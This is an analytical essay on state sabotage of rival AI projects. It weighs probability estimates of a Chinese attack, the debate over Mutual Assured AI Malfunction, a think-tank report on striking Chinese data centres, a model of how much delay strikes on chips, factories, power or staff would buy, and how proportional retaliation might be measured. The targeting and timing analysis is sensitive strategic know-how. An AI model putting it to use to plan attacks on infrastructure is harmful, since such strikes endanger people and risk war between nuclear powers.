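The main reason to expect China to act is that it could not trust an American promise to leave it alone, since a United States with a decisive advantage would be free to break that promise. Delaney considers whether the United States could bind itself by building into its AI a refusal to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would accept so strong a constraint. He also notes that even an advantage that guaranteed victory might not prevent heavy losses. The United States might therefore decide that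 subduing China was not worth it, but China could hardly rely on that.

China's main reason to hold back, especially from missile strikes, is fear of retaliation. Delaney adds that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. China might also hold back because it hopes to catch up by copying or stealing American models. Governments also regard bombing a company's computers as outrageous, although cyberattacks are already routine. Delaney thinks a war over Taiwan would weaken this inhibition, since further attacks on American soil would then seem less extraordinary. During such a war, it would be hard to tell whether China had struck a data-centre campus to win the war or to stop an AI project.

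**The United States backs down (about 60%).** Delaney expects pressure for a settlement because American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. China would probably offer to limit its own AI work in return, since a government frightened enough to attack would also accept limits. An American president could present the retreat as caution about AI safety. But politicians might reject any settlement as surrender. The United States might also assume China is bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" and rarely acted on them. Or it might continue its AI work in fortified data centres or spread its training over many places.

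### What the 25% measures

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%, which is the only combined number Delaney reports. His estimates imply three other outcomes as well.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China delays American AI by six months, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
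| China delays American AI by six months, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The 25% is better read as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives up trying to build superintelligence alone. Delaney describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but by his own definition the attacks in the last two rows all cause that much delay, and those rows total 42%. The chance of any attack must be higher still, because the upper rows include failed and minor attacks.

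The calculation also leaves out deterrence that works without an attack. If China only threatened to attack and the United States slowed down, Delaney's test would count the premise that China acts as false, because no attack would have caused a delay. His conclusion, as worded, covers threats as well as actions, so a reader who expects threats to be enough would put the chance of American restraint above 25%.

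The 17% in the table covers the cases in which China has done serious damage and the United States refuses to yield. It is the most important figure in the table for anyone worried about war, because a war that began with an attack on an AI project would most probably begin in one of these cases. The United States might retaliate, or it might absorb the loss and rebuild somewhere safer. Delaney does not estimate how often each would happen.

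Delaney says he treats the premises as largely independent, though he doesn't strictly need to, because each figure already assumes that the earlier premises are true. But changing one figure can mean that others should change too. Delaney observes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response, so a change in American resolve should also change China's behaviour.

Suppose the chance that the United States backs down is 30% instead of 60%. If China doesn't notice, it attacks as often as before, and the chance of a damaging attack that meets American refusal rises from 17% to 29%. If China does notice and its willingness to attack falls by half (an illustrative figure), that chance drops to about 15%. American determination could thus make a confrontation more or less likely, depending on whether China believes in it beforehand, and the risk is greatest if China is sure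 that a determined United States will back down.

### Critics and replies

Delaney and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had already criticised the thesis in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which listed seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable and argued that AI meets none of them in the same way. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised similar doubts, as did David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants a halt to superintelligence research. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to all these critics in September 2025, in a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

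One dispute is over whether states can set workable red lines for AI development. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI advances gradually through more chips and larger training runs, and Wildeford and Delaney think a country could move in steps so small that none would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence doesn't require exact ones. Courts apply inexact standards such as "reasonable", and nobody has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack, although Washington has never specified what would provoke it to retaliate. A mild act of sabotage can also warn a rival that it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

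The grid is a weaker example than it looks, because a national blackout is sudden and everyone would notice it, whereas recursion happens gradually. From the outside, a laboratory where AI does 90% of the research looks much like one where it does all of it. Delaney, writing later and alone, still called recursion a fuzzy line, though he agreed that a gradual series of attacks could show the other side where the line was.

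This makes poor visibility a problem too. Wildeford and Delaney warn that companies could train AI underground or across scattered sites, and that a rival might be unable to judge how dangerous a model was even if it knew where the chips were. Rehman and colleagues fear instead that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Abecassis argues that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without a theory of deterrence. That is fair, but poor visibility remains a bigger problem for a state that relies on sabotage than for one that doesn't. They propose inspections and other transparency measures, which rivals would have to agree on.

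Fear of retaliation may be the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering even a cyberattack on an American AI project would have to weigh that, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous. Rehman and colleagues had also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja do not deny the risk of retaliation, but they argue that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggressive act, that sabotage in response is self-defence, and that other governments will come to see it that way.

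Hendrycks and Khoja mention the possibility of American nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks to show that a vague threat can deter. If it does, it should also deter China from sabotaging American AI, at least when the sabotage would do great damage. The thesis holds only if states fear sabotage of their own projects more than the consequences of sabotaging someone else's, and Hendrycks and Khoja offer no evidence about which fear is greater.

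Wildeford and Delaney also see no equivalent of an assured second strike. Under MAD, both sides know that enough missiles would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Nobody knows whether a state's ability to retaliate would survive an attack by advanced AI, and an attack on AI may achieve little, because the owners can rebuild or move the work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a second strike is the wrong standard, because in their scheme a state sabotages a dangerous project before it succeeds, rather than waiting to be attacked. They add that the rival doesn't have to know who did it, since the prospect of sabotage can deter regardless of who might carry it out.

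The reply is right about how AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence, but the difference makes AI deterrence less stable. A country with a secure second strike can wait during a crisis because it will still be able to retaliate later. A country that fears a rival's superintelligence has to act before the project is finished or protected, so the danger grows the longer it waits. Hendrycks and Khoja compared their scheme with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States was at war with it within six months of their article.

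Rehman and colleagues further object that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up under threat or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape attack. Abecassis also thinks a determined rival would lose too little from an attack to be deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it fails to stop the project, because the rival would have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research, and might avoid the riskiest methods. If the rival fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, others would at least know its intentions. They doubt that any state would continue under these conditions.

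That answer defends a more modest claim than the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction implies. Sabotage that slows a rival and raises its costs may be worthwhile, but it would not assure either side of the outcome. Extending the threat to power stations, ports or cities would make it a much stronger deterrent, because the rival would lose more than its AI project, but would also make it much harder to carry out without a war.

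Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubt that governments have the foresight to act at all, because training an AI is normal business and firing missiles at a data centre would be an extraordinary response. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on rivals or prepare cyberattacks, and that mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have sounded absurd in 1930. Both points are plausible, and they suggest that states are already taking the lower steps on the escalation ladder. They are much weaker evidence that a president or party leader would order a missile strike because of a forecast.

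### Deterrence compared with a race

Whether the threat of sabotage makes war more likely depends on what would happen without it. The alternative that worries most writers is an open race. According to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), competition between the leading AI powers will probably intensify as the technology comes within reach. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They prefer international cooperation, but allow that carefully designed deterrence might be another, much less risky alternative to a race.

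Hendrycks and Khoja think escalation is unavoidable if rational states race without cooperative measures, and that a country such as Russia might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' models. In their view, sabotage will happen anyway, and a publicly understood escalation ladder makes it less likely to escalate out of control. Wildeford and Delaney are not convinced, and suggest that the United States could instead protect its data centres, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed rules.

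The disagreement is largely about whether states would attack one another's projects anyway. If such attacks are bound to happen, rules for them can only help, but if states would otherwise do nothing, teaching them to see a large data centre as a threat to their survival could cause attacks. Delaney's figures give some support to the second possibility, since 58% of his total lies in futures where China does not carry out an effective attack.

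Someone who knew all these probabilities would still have to decide which outcome was worse. Delaney compares a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown and an uninterrupted American race. The choice depends partly on the odds of solving alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. A person who thinks this nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some missile strikes to get one. Someone who expects a nuclear war to cause a nuclear winter would want to avoid escalation above all. People also disagree about how much they value a future shared with China compared with one the United States controls.

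### Strikes on Chinese data centres

Most of this literature casts China as the attacker. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on 27 August 2026, reverses the roles. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration and now works at CNAS, the Washington think tank that also ran the war games Kim and Colby cite. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. One phase of his analysis considers a world in which either the United States or China has AGI, but not both.

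Stokes's main recommendation on force, as worded in his summary, is only that the government run a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. The summary does not mention military strikes. The other eight recommendations include diplomatic channels with China and better tracking of AI progress.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also quotes the remark that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". The French technology site Developpez.com reports in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*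 (2026) that Stokes called bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The South China Morning Post reported on the event and the report the next day, and the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 summarised its story in *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). The Chinese headline says that an American think tank proposed military strikes and calls this extremely reckless, but Stokes proposed that the government study strikes, including preventive strikes before China had AGI, as one of several options.

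William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called it reckless to attack data centres because of what China might or might not do with them later, and warned that it could lead to a war between two nuclear powers. His objection applies equally to a Chinese strike on the United States. In both cases the attacker would kill people and destroy property to prevent something that had not yet happened and that its own experts might disagree about.

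Stokes himself gives a reason for restraint. CNAS states in the summary that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. A government that accepted this would have more time to respond and less reason to attack. The United States could also copy or steal the Chinese system, an option Stokes recommends preparing for. Theft would narrow the gap between the two countries without destroying anything, although Stokes concedes that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to steal technology.

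华侨网 acknowledges that a think-tank report is not American policy, but argues that openly discussing such strikes damages relations. The report also gives Chinese planners reason to feel threatened, as Delaney assumes they will. They can cite a former White House official who wants Washington to study how it might bomb Chinese data centres, and they have the same reasons to study attacks on American ones.

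## How much delay the destruction of computing capacity buys

Bombing a rival's AI data centres would only delay its project, since a rich country can build more. Delaney set six months as the shortest delay worth counting. Another researcher's 2026 quantitative model suggests that even very large attacks on compute would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and by no more than about three if they came in the last year of development. To gain that much time, the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, many of them in a nuclear-armed state.

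### The strike model

The model starts with the amount of "effective compute" a country needs to reach a given level of AI. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives the usual definition, which measures progress by how much larger a training run would have to be to get the same result without new ideas. If a better training method halves the computation needed to train an AI system, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. An attacker who destroys the chips does not destroy the method, which its users still know and have on file.

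The strike model's two targets are an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers and full superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) supplies both targets and the rate of software progress. World compute grows at the rate projected in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the same group, and Epoch AI's data give each country's share and the number of sites that hold it. The model then removes part of one country's compute on a chosen date and recalculates when that country reaches each target.

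The attacks come in three sizes. A minimal strike hits either the largest data centres or the factories that make AI chips. A medium strike hits both at once. A maximal strike does the same, then destroys 90% of the new compute that comes online each month.

Minimal strikes on data centres cause little delay, even when they destroy 90% of a country's compute. Strikes on the factories alone can cause nearly ten times as much delay, but only if they come early. Medium strikes don't increase the maximum delay much, but they remain effective until later in development. Maximal strikes cause the longest delays.

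### Why one strike achieves so little

A much simpler calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows where these results come from. Call today's capacity 1, and suppose it multiplies by g every year, so that the plan is to have g^t after t years. A strike destroys a share f. If building continues as planned, capacity then stays f below the plan, however large the plan becomes. A project that needs a capacity of g^T, originally due in T years, must wait until the plan reaches g^T + f. The delay in years is therefore:

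log_g(1 + f·g^(−T))

The logarithm is the number of years capacity takes to multiply by the amount in brackets.

Suppose capacity doubles every year and a strike destroys 90% of it. If the project was about to reach its target (T = 0), the delay is about 11 months, because one year of planned construction adds as much capacity as existed before the attack. If the target was two years away (T = 2), the project needs four times the pre-strike capacity. The strike destroyed less than a quarter of that, so the delay is only 3.5 months. On these figures, a strike passes Delaney's six-month test only if the target was due within about thirteen months.

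The delay grows more slowly than the share of capacity destroyed. Destroying half of all capacity delays an imminent target by seven months, and destroying every chip delays it by exactly a year. In this calculation, no single strike can cause a delay longer than the time capacity takes to double.

If the attacker also destroys 90% of all new capacity, the country always has a tenth of what it planned. It reaches a given target only when its planned capacity is ten times that target. This delays the target by log_2(10) years, or about 3.3, whether it was due tomorrow or in a decade.

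Destroying 90% of American compute might not be possible. The strike model assumes that most future chips will sit in a few dozen large clusters. But even if every site Epoch AI tracks were American, destroying them all would remove just over a third of the country's compute (26 of the 72 percentage points it holds of the world total). In the illustration, that loss delays an imminent target by about five months. The actual delay could be longer, because the biggest sites probably matter more to frontier training than their share of compute implies. Still, the several dozen targets in the strike model look like a minimum.

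### Attacks on the chip supply

Most of the compute a country will have in five years does not exist yet, so an attacker can remove more of it by stopping production than by destroying what is already running. There are also fewer factories than data centres. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. Three firms make the memory. The 92% figure comes from a 2021 source, and TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, but production is still extremely concentrated. In the strike model, fewer than a dozen factories are critical, and their loss would probably prevent more than 90% of new AI compute for years.

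Suppose computing capacity would normally double every year, but an attack on chip factories cuts production by 90% for three years. Production then returns to its original schedule.

| Attack (illustration) | Delay if the target was due now | Delay if the target was due in two years |
|---|---|---|
| One strike on 90% of data-centre capacity | 11 months | 3.5 months |
| Chip production cut by 90% for three years | None | 16 months |
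| Both | 3 years | 18 months |
| 90% of existing and all later capacity destroyed | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |

Destroying chip factories does not delay a project that already has the chips it needs. It works best years in advance, when the attacker has the least evidence that the project is dangerous. By the time an AI is powerful enough to cause alarm, its owner will have installed most of the necessary hardware, so an attacker who wants to delay the project has to target the data centres.

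Attacking the factories would also widen the conflict. Most are in Taiwan, so the attacker would be destroying the main industry of a third party whose status is already the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. China would hurt itself too if it attacked, because it relies on Nvidia chips made by TSMC, some bought legally and some smuggled. The strike model limits the damage to TSMC and SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, to keep South Korean, Dutch and other suppliers out of the war. Their governments might still regard the loss of their companies' largest customer as an attack on their own economies.

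### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

The defender can recover much of the lost time without building anything. Epoch AI points out that the leading AI laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI compute. Cloud customers, advertising systems and smaller companies use much of the rest. A government that believed it was in a race for survival could take those chips and give them to its best laboratory.

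In the strike model, the government transfers 90% of all surviving and future compute to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike, and after some minimal strikes the company ends up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. An attack could therefore speed up the research it was meant to slow. For example, China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI but frighten the US government into accelerating it.

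Suppose, for example, that the leading laboratory has a fifth of the country's compute and spends half of it on improving its models, the proportion that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes for a laboratory working at full speed. Its research then uses 10% of the national total. A strike destroys 90% of the country's compute, and the government gives the laboratory 90% of what remains. The laboratory now has 9% of the original total and uses all of it for research, so its research has lost only a tenth of its compute, although the country has lost 90%. If the attacker had hit only the chip factories and the government had given the laboratory the same share, the laboratory would have nine times as much research compute as before.

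These results depend on the model's assumption that the transfer happens in the same month as the strike. The surviving chips would be of different types and spread across many buildings, with slower links between them than a single campus has. They could run experiments and AI research assistants fairly soon, but combining them for one large training run would be harder. The owners would object, and businesses and hospitals would lose more of the services they rely on, just after the attack had taken away most of them. A democracy might manage this in a war for survival. It would be much harder to justify after the loss of two or three data centres, though it would also be less necessary then.

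### Whether building would continue

The strike model also assumes that the defender keeps building as planned, but its maker acknowledges that private investors might not. A bank that lends for a data centre expects it to stand for many years. After an attack, insurers would raise their prices or withdraw, and companies might move new projects abroad.

Investors would probably take even the threat of further interruptions seriously, because delays to data centres are expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the cost of a facility in different countries and found that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price, and about three times as much as a moderate tariff on servers. Expensive chips lose value while they sit unused for lack of a building or a power connection, which is one reason companies accept high power prices to open sooner.

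In the illustration, a complete halt in construction extends the delay by the length of the halt. If investors pulled out and nobody built anything for a year after the strike, the delay would grow from 11 months to 23, and the halt would account for more than half of it. A government could step in with guarantees or its own money, and would have a strong reason to do so if it thought AI was important enough for an enemy to bomb. To keep the delay at 11 months, it would only have to maintain the existing construction plan, since the calculation includes no extra building to replace what the country lost. Factories would also keep making chips during a short halt, and companies could install the stockpile afterwards.

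### Growth rates

The faster compute grows, the sooner new construction replaces what a strike destroys. The strike model's baseline is Dean's forecast, in which world AI compute grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year. Growth has since been faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute that year as in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

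That pace may not last. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, annual growth falls from a historical 3.4 times to about 2.2 times today and 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because the world cannot make enough of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. The forecast measures capacity in gigawatts, whereas Epoch AI counts the equivalent number of H100 chips, which may partly explain why they disagree about the present. Applying the formula to a range of growth rates shows how much the delay depends on them.

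| Annual growth (illustration) | One strike on 90%, target due now | One strike on 90%, target due in two years | 90% of existing and all later capacity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months | 1 month | 2.1 years |
| 2.2 times | 10 months | 2.6 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.25 times | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 10.3 years |

At the pace of 2025, a single strike would pass Delaney's six-month test only if it came within about two months of the target date. The same strike would gain years at the pace expected for 2031. The strike model may therefore overstate the delay an attacker could cause in the next year or two and understate it after that. If superintelligence takes until the 2030s and chip production has levelled off by then, bombing data centres will look more worthwhile than it does now.

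### Software progress

The simple formula can give longer delays than the strike model because it counts only hardware. In a maximal strike, damaged factories make few chips and the attacker destroys most of those. If each step removes 90%, the country has 1% of its planned capacity, and the formula gives a delay of 6.6 years if capacity doubles every year. In the strike model, the delay from an attack in the final year never exceeds about three years, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the chips they have.

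If software efficiency triples every year while hardware doubles, and the attack doesn't slow the researchers down, the delay from a single strike falls from 11 months to between six and seven, and the delay from continuous destruction falls from 3.3 years to about 15 months. Progress could be far faster once AI does the research. Redwood Research's median guess is a millionfold gain in effective compute in the first year after full automation. At that pace, a laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its chips would make up for the loss in two months.

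But a laboratory that has lost nine-tenths of its chips would not keep up that pace. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and the AI systems that would be doing the research need chips too. How much a strike slows software progress depends on whether a shortage of ideas or of experiments limits it more, and forecasters disagree about that.

The AI Futures Project's model is also very sensitive to some of its assumptions. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticises one parameter in particular, which governs whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows at an accelerating rate. Changing it can move the forecast date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. An attacker using the strike model would not know which year was the last year of development,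 and so would not know which of the strike model's results applied.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that improvements in algorithms, hardware and training across scattered sites will eventually allow AI to progress beyond today's frontier without large data centres. A state that relied on bombing to prevent superintelligence would then have to find many small targets instead of a few large ones.

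### Power supply and staff

The strike model covers only chips and the factories that make them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists data, connectivity, energy and workforce as possible chokepoints for AI, alongside computing capacity. Cutting off a campus's electricity would shut it down, but the chips would survive, and their owner could move them to a site that still had power.

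People may be harder to replace than machines. A few thousand researchers and engineers do most of the work at the leading laboratories, and Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* treats disrupting talent as a separate option from striking data centres. Killing scientists would be at least as provocative as destroying buildings, and it would cause less delay as AI takes over more of the research.

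An enemy could also slow construction without destroying anything. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that a foreign state could use information operations to amplify local anger at data centres and at the power and water projects that serve them. If such a campaign held up permits for a year, it would cause more delay than most of the single strikes in the tables. The strike model leaves out power, staff and politics, so it understates the delay a determined enemy could cause, though not necessarily the delay that missiles could cause.

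### When, how widely and how often to strike

The best time to attack chip factories is years before the danger arrives, while the best time to attack data centres is just before the rival finishes training its model. An attacker who waits until training is finished gains nothing, because the owner can copy the model's files to other sites.

*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the final period of development takes 18 months at full speed. If computing capacity kept growing at its 2025 rate, a strike at the start of that period would buy less than two months of delay, compared with seven months at the end. A cautious leader would still worry about waiting too long, and an attacker that struck too early, as Rehman and colleagues feared, might conclude that it had to strike again.

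Because a single strike would gain little time, an attacker also has reason to strike widely. Hitting a few data centres would be the least provocative option, and the attacker could present the strike as limited and offer talks at the same time, but new construction would soon replace the lost capacity. To gain a year or more, the attacker would probably have to hit dozens of data centres and factories at about the same time, and the victim could easily mistake this for the start of a general war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but that they probably would not do so here, partly because they might be unable to eliminate the rival's AI programme.

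Only continued attacks hold a determined rival back for long, and they are also the hardest to end. Whenever the victim built a new data centre campus, the attacker would have to bomb again or lose the delay it had gained, and each attack would give the victim another reason to retaliate. A ceasefire would be difficult to agree because the victim would want to rebuild and the attacker could not allow it.

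A short delay might still be worthwhile if the attacker only wanted to take the lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months, down from more than a year. A strike that delayed the leader by four months could in principle put the other country ahead. But the victim would presumably try to set the attacker back by at least as much, and China, which has far less compute, could end up further behind.

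Time gained by force may also be less useful than time gained by agreement. A country that has just lost its data centres would probably move the next ones into protected sites under military control and put more effort into AI weapons. Its researchers would have little reason to spend the extra months making AI safe, and its leaders would have less reason to treat the attacker generously if they won. The best use of the delay might be to negotiate limits and inspections, but the two governments would have to do so soon after an attack that had killed people in one of their countries.

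## What counts as a reply in kind

A government that has just lost a computing campus may well retaliate before it negotiates. If it replies in kind, the two sides could stop once they are even, but they may not agree on when that is. One government may count the data centres each side has lost, while the other counts chips or measures the share of national computing capacity lost. If the two countries have very different amounts of compute, the size of an equal reply will depend heavily on which measure is used.

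### Three measures of equal damage

Suppose side A has 40 sites with two units of compute each, and side B has 10 sites with one unit each. B attacks one of A's sites, destroying 2.5% of A's compute. A could match the attack in three ways.

| Measure | What A destroys | What B loses |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of target (one site for one site) | One site | 1 unit, or 10% |
| Same absolute damage (unit for unit) | Two sites | 2 units, or 20% |
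| Same share of the total (share for share) | A quarter of one site | 0.25 units, or 2.5% |

A could sincerely describe any of these replies as equal, although the largest does eight times the damage of the smallest. The smallest would be hard to carry out, since missiles can't reliably destroy only a quarter of a data centre.

Now suppose A strikes first and destroys one of B's sites. B has lost a tenth of its compute, and it has to destroy four of A's sites to take a tenth of A's. When it does, A loses eight units. If A counts units, it will reply by destroying eight of B's nine remaining sites. After these three moves, B has lost 90% of its compute and A has lost 10%, although each side has matched the previous attack exactly by its own measure. To match its latest loss, B would have to destroy 32 of A's 36 remaining sites.

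Agreeing on a measure would prevent this spiral, but the exchange could still be very uneven. If the two sides trade site for site, B has none left after ten rounds and A still has 30. Both would run out at the same time only if each lost an equal share of what it had. A has little reason to accept that measure, because it would lose eight units for every one it destroyed.

All three measures leave out the people killed and the services interrupted, which may matter more to the public than chips do. The law of war has a different test of proportionality.

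### American and Chinese compute

The real gap between the United States and China is nearly as wide as the gap between A and B. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the compute sold since 2022 and China has 10%, a ratio of about seven to one, and the US lead is growing. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, the United States acquired 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are slower models.

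The gap is much smaller in electrical power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and at more than 24 gigawatts in China. On those figures, China has about 43% as much data-centre capacity as the United States, but only about 14% as much AI compute. They also found that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, so two governments could disagree about the totals even if they agreed on which unit to use.

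Individual sites also differ greatly in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) compares Colossus 2 in Memphis with a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye estimated the Huawei site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably fill it. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's. In their search of Chinese sites, they found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

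Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 but about 18% of its power and capital cost, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt and per dollar. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American one at 946 megawatts and $35.8 billion in August 2026.

Suppose China destroyed Colossus 2 and the United States wanted to reply in kind. The number of campuses like Horinger it would have to destroy depends on how equivalence is measured.

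| Measure | Campuses like Horinger |
|---|---|
| One site for one site | 1 |
| Same share of national AI compute | About 2 |
| Same cost or electrical power | 5 or 6 |
| Same amount of AI compute | About 14 |

Fourteen such campuses would hold more than half of the AI compute China had at the end of 2025. This is based on Epoch AI's median estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then, roughly a third of China's total. China may not have fourteen sites that large, so the attack would have to cover many smaller ones and would look much like an attempt to destroy its whole AI industry. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger is also uncertain. They are 90% confident that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000 H100s, so the number of campuses in the last row could be anywhere from 8 to 31.

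Matching shares gave the mildest reply in the example of A and B, but here the mildest reply is one site for one site. The order changes because Colossus 2 is unusually large even by American standards, whereas all of A's sites were the same size. A government that wants a mild reply must therefore know how compute is distributed in both countries before it chooses a measure.

A data centre's location is also an imperfect guide to who a strike would harm. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many of the systems it counts are available remotely, for instance through cloud services, so their users may be in other countries. SpaceX's AI division owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic among the users. A strike aimed at one company or country could therefore interrupt work at other companies and in other countries.

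The same loss would also last longer in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of construction to nearly full operation. Chinese leaders might reasonably measure damage by how long it takes to repair. They could then see a reply as several times too large even if Washington thought it was equal.

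### Rivals with little compute

Some attackers have almost no data centres comparable to the ones they might destroy. Iran has no campus on the scale of the largest American ones, and Russia has far less AI compute than China. The United States could still destroy the same share of either country's compute as it had lost itself, but that might mean destroying a few racks in return for a campus worth tens of billions of dollars, and a president would struggle to present that as a reply at all. Matching the absolute damage might be impossible, because the attacker's whole country might not contain enough chips.

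A state with few data centres has little to fear from a rule of data centre for data centre, which weakens deterrence. The victim is therefore likely to choose something else that the attacker values. The base that launched the attack may be worth little as a target once the missiles have gone, and a hired saboteur leaves no base to hit. Power stations, refineries and fuel terminals are probably the most likely substitutes, because nearly every country has them and they are expensive and hard to hide. Data centres also depend so heavily on electricity that a government could describe an attack on the enemy's power supply as a related reply.

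The attacker might not accept that description, since its homes and hospitals would lose power too. If it then replied in kind, it would aim at American power stations. Within three moves, a dispute about computing would have become a campaign against electricity supply, even if each government had tried to match the other's last move.

### Tit-for-tat

Matching replies can still limit a conflict. One reason, from Schelling's idea of tacit limits, is that both sides can easily recognise "the same again" without talking. The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave another in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), which reports two computer tournaments based on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other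 gets nothing.

Defecting always scores more in a single round, but the same players met many times and could respond to earlier moves. Fourteen people submitted strategies for the first tournament and sixty-two for the second. Tit-for-tat, a very short program from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. As a rule for reprisals, this would mean never striking first, answering each strike once, and stopping when the other side stops.

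Tit-for-tat can't score more than its opponent in any single match. It won Axelrod's tournaments because it got many different opponents to cooperate, which gave both players good scores. A leader who wants to finish each exchange slightly ahead is following a different strategy, which Axelrod's results do not support.

### Misread moves

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose both players are cooperating and the first wrongly believes that the second has defected. The first retaliates in the next round, the second copies that retaliation a round later, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. Their average falls from 3 points a round to 2.5. Another mistake may restore cooperation or make both defect at the same time. The mathematician Per Molander showed in 1985 that two tit-for-tat players who make even rare random mistakes will average 2.25 points a round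 in a long enough game, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins.

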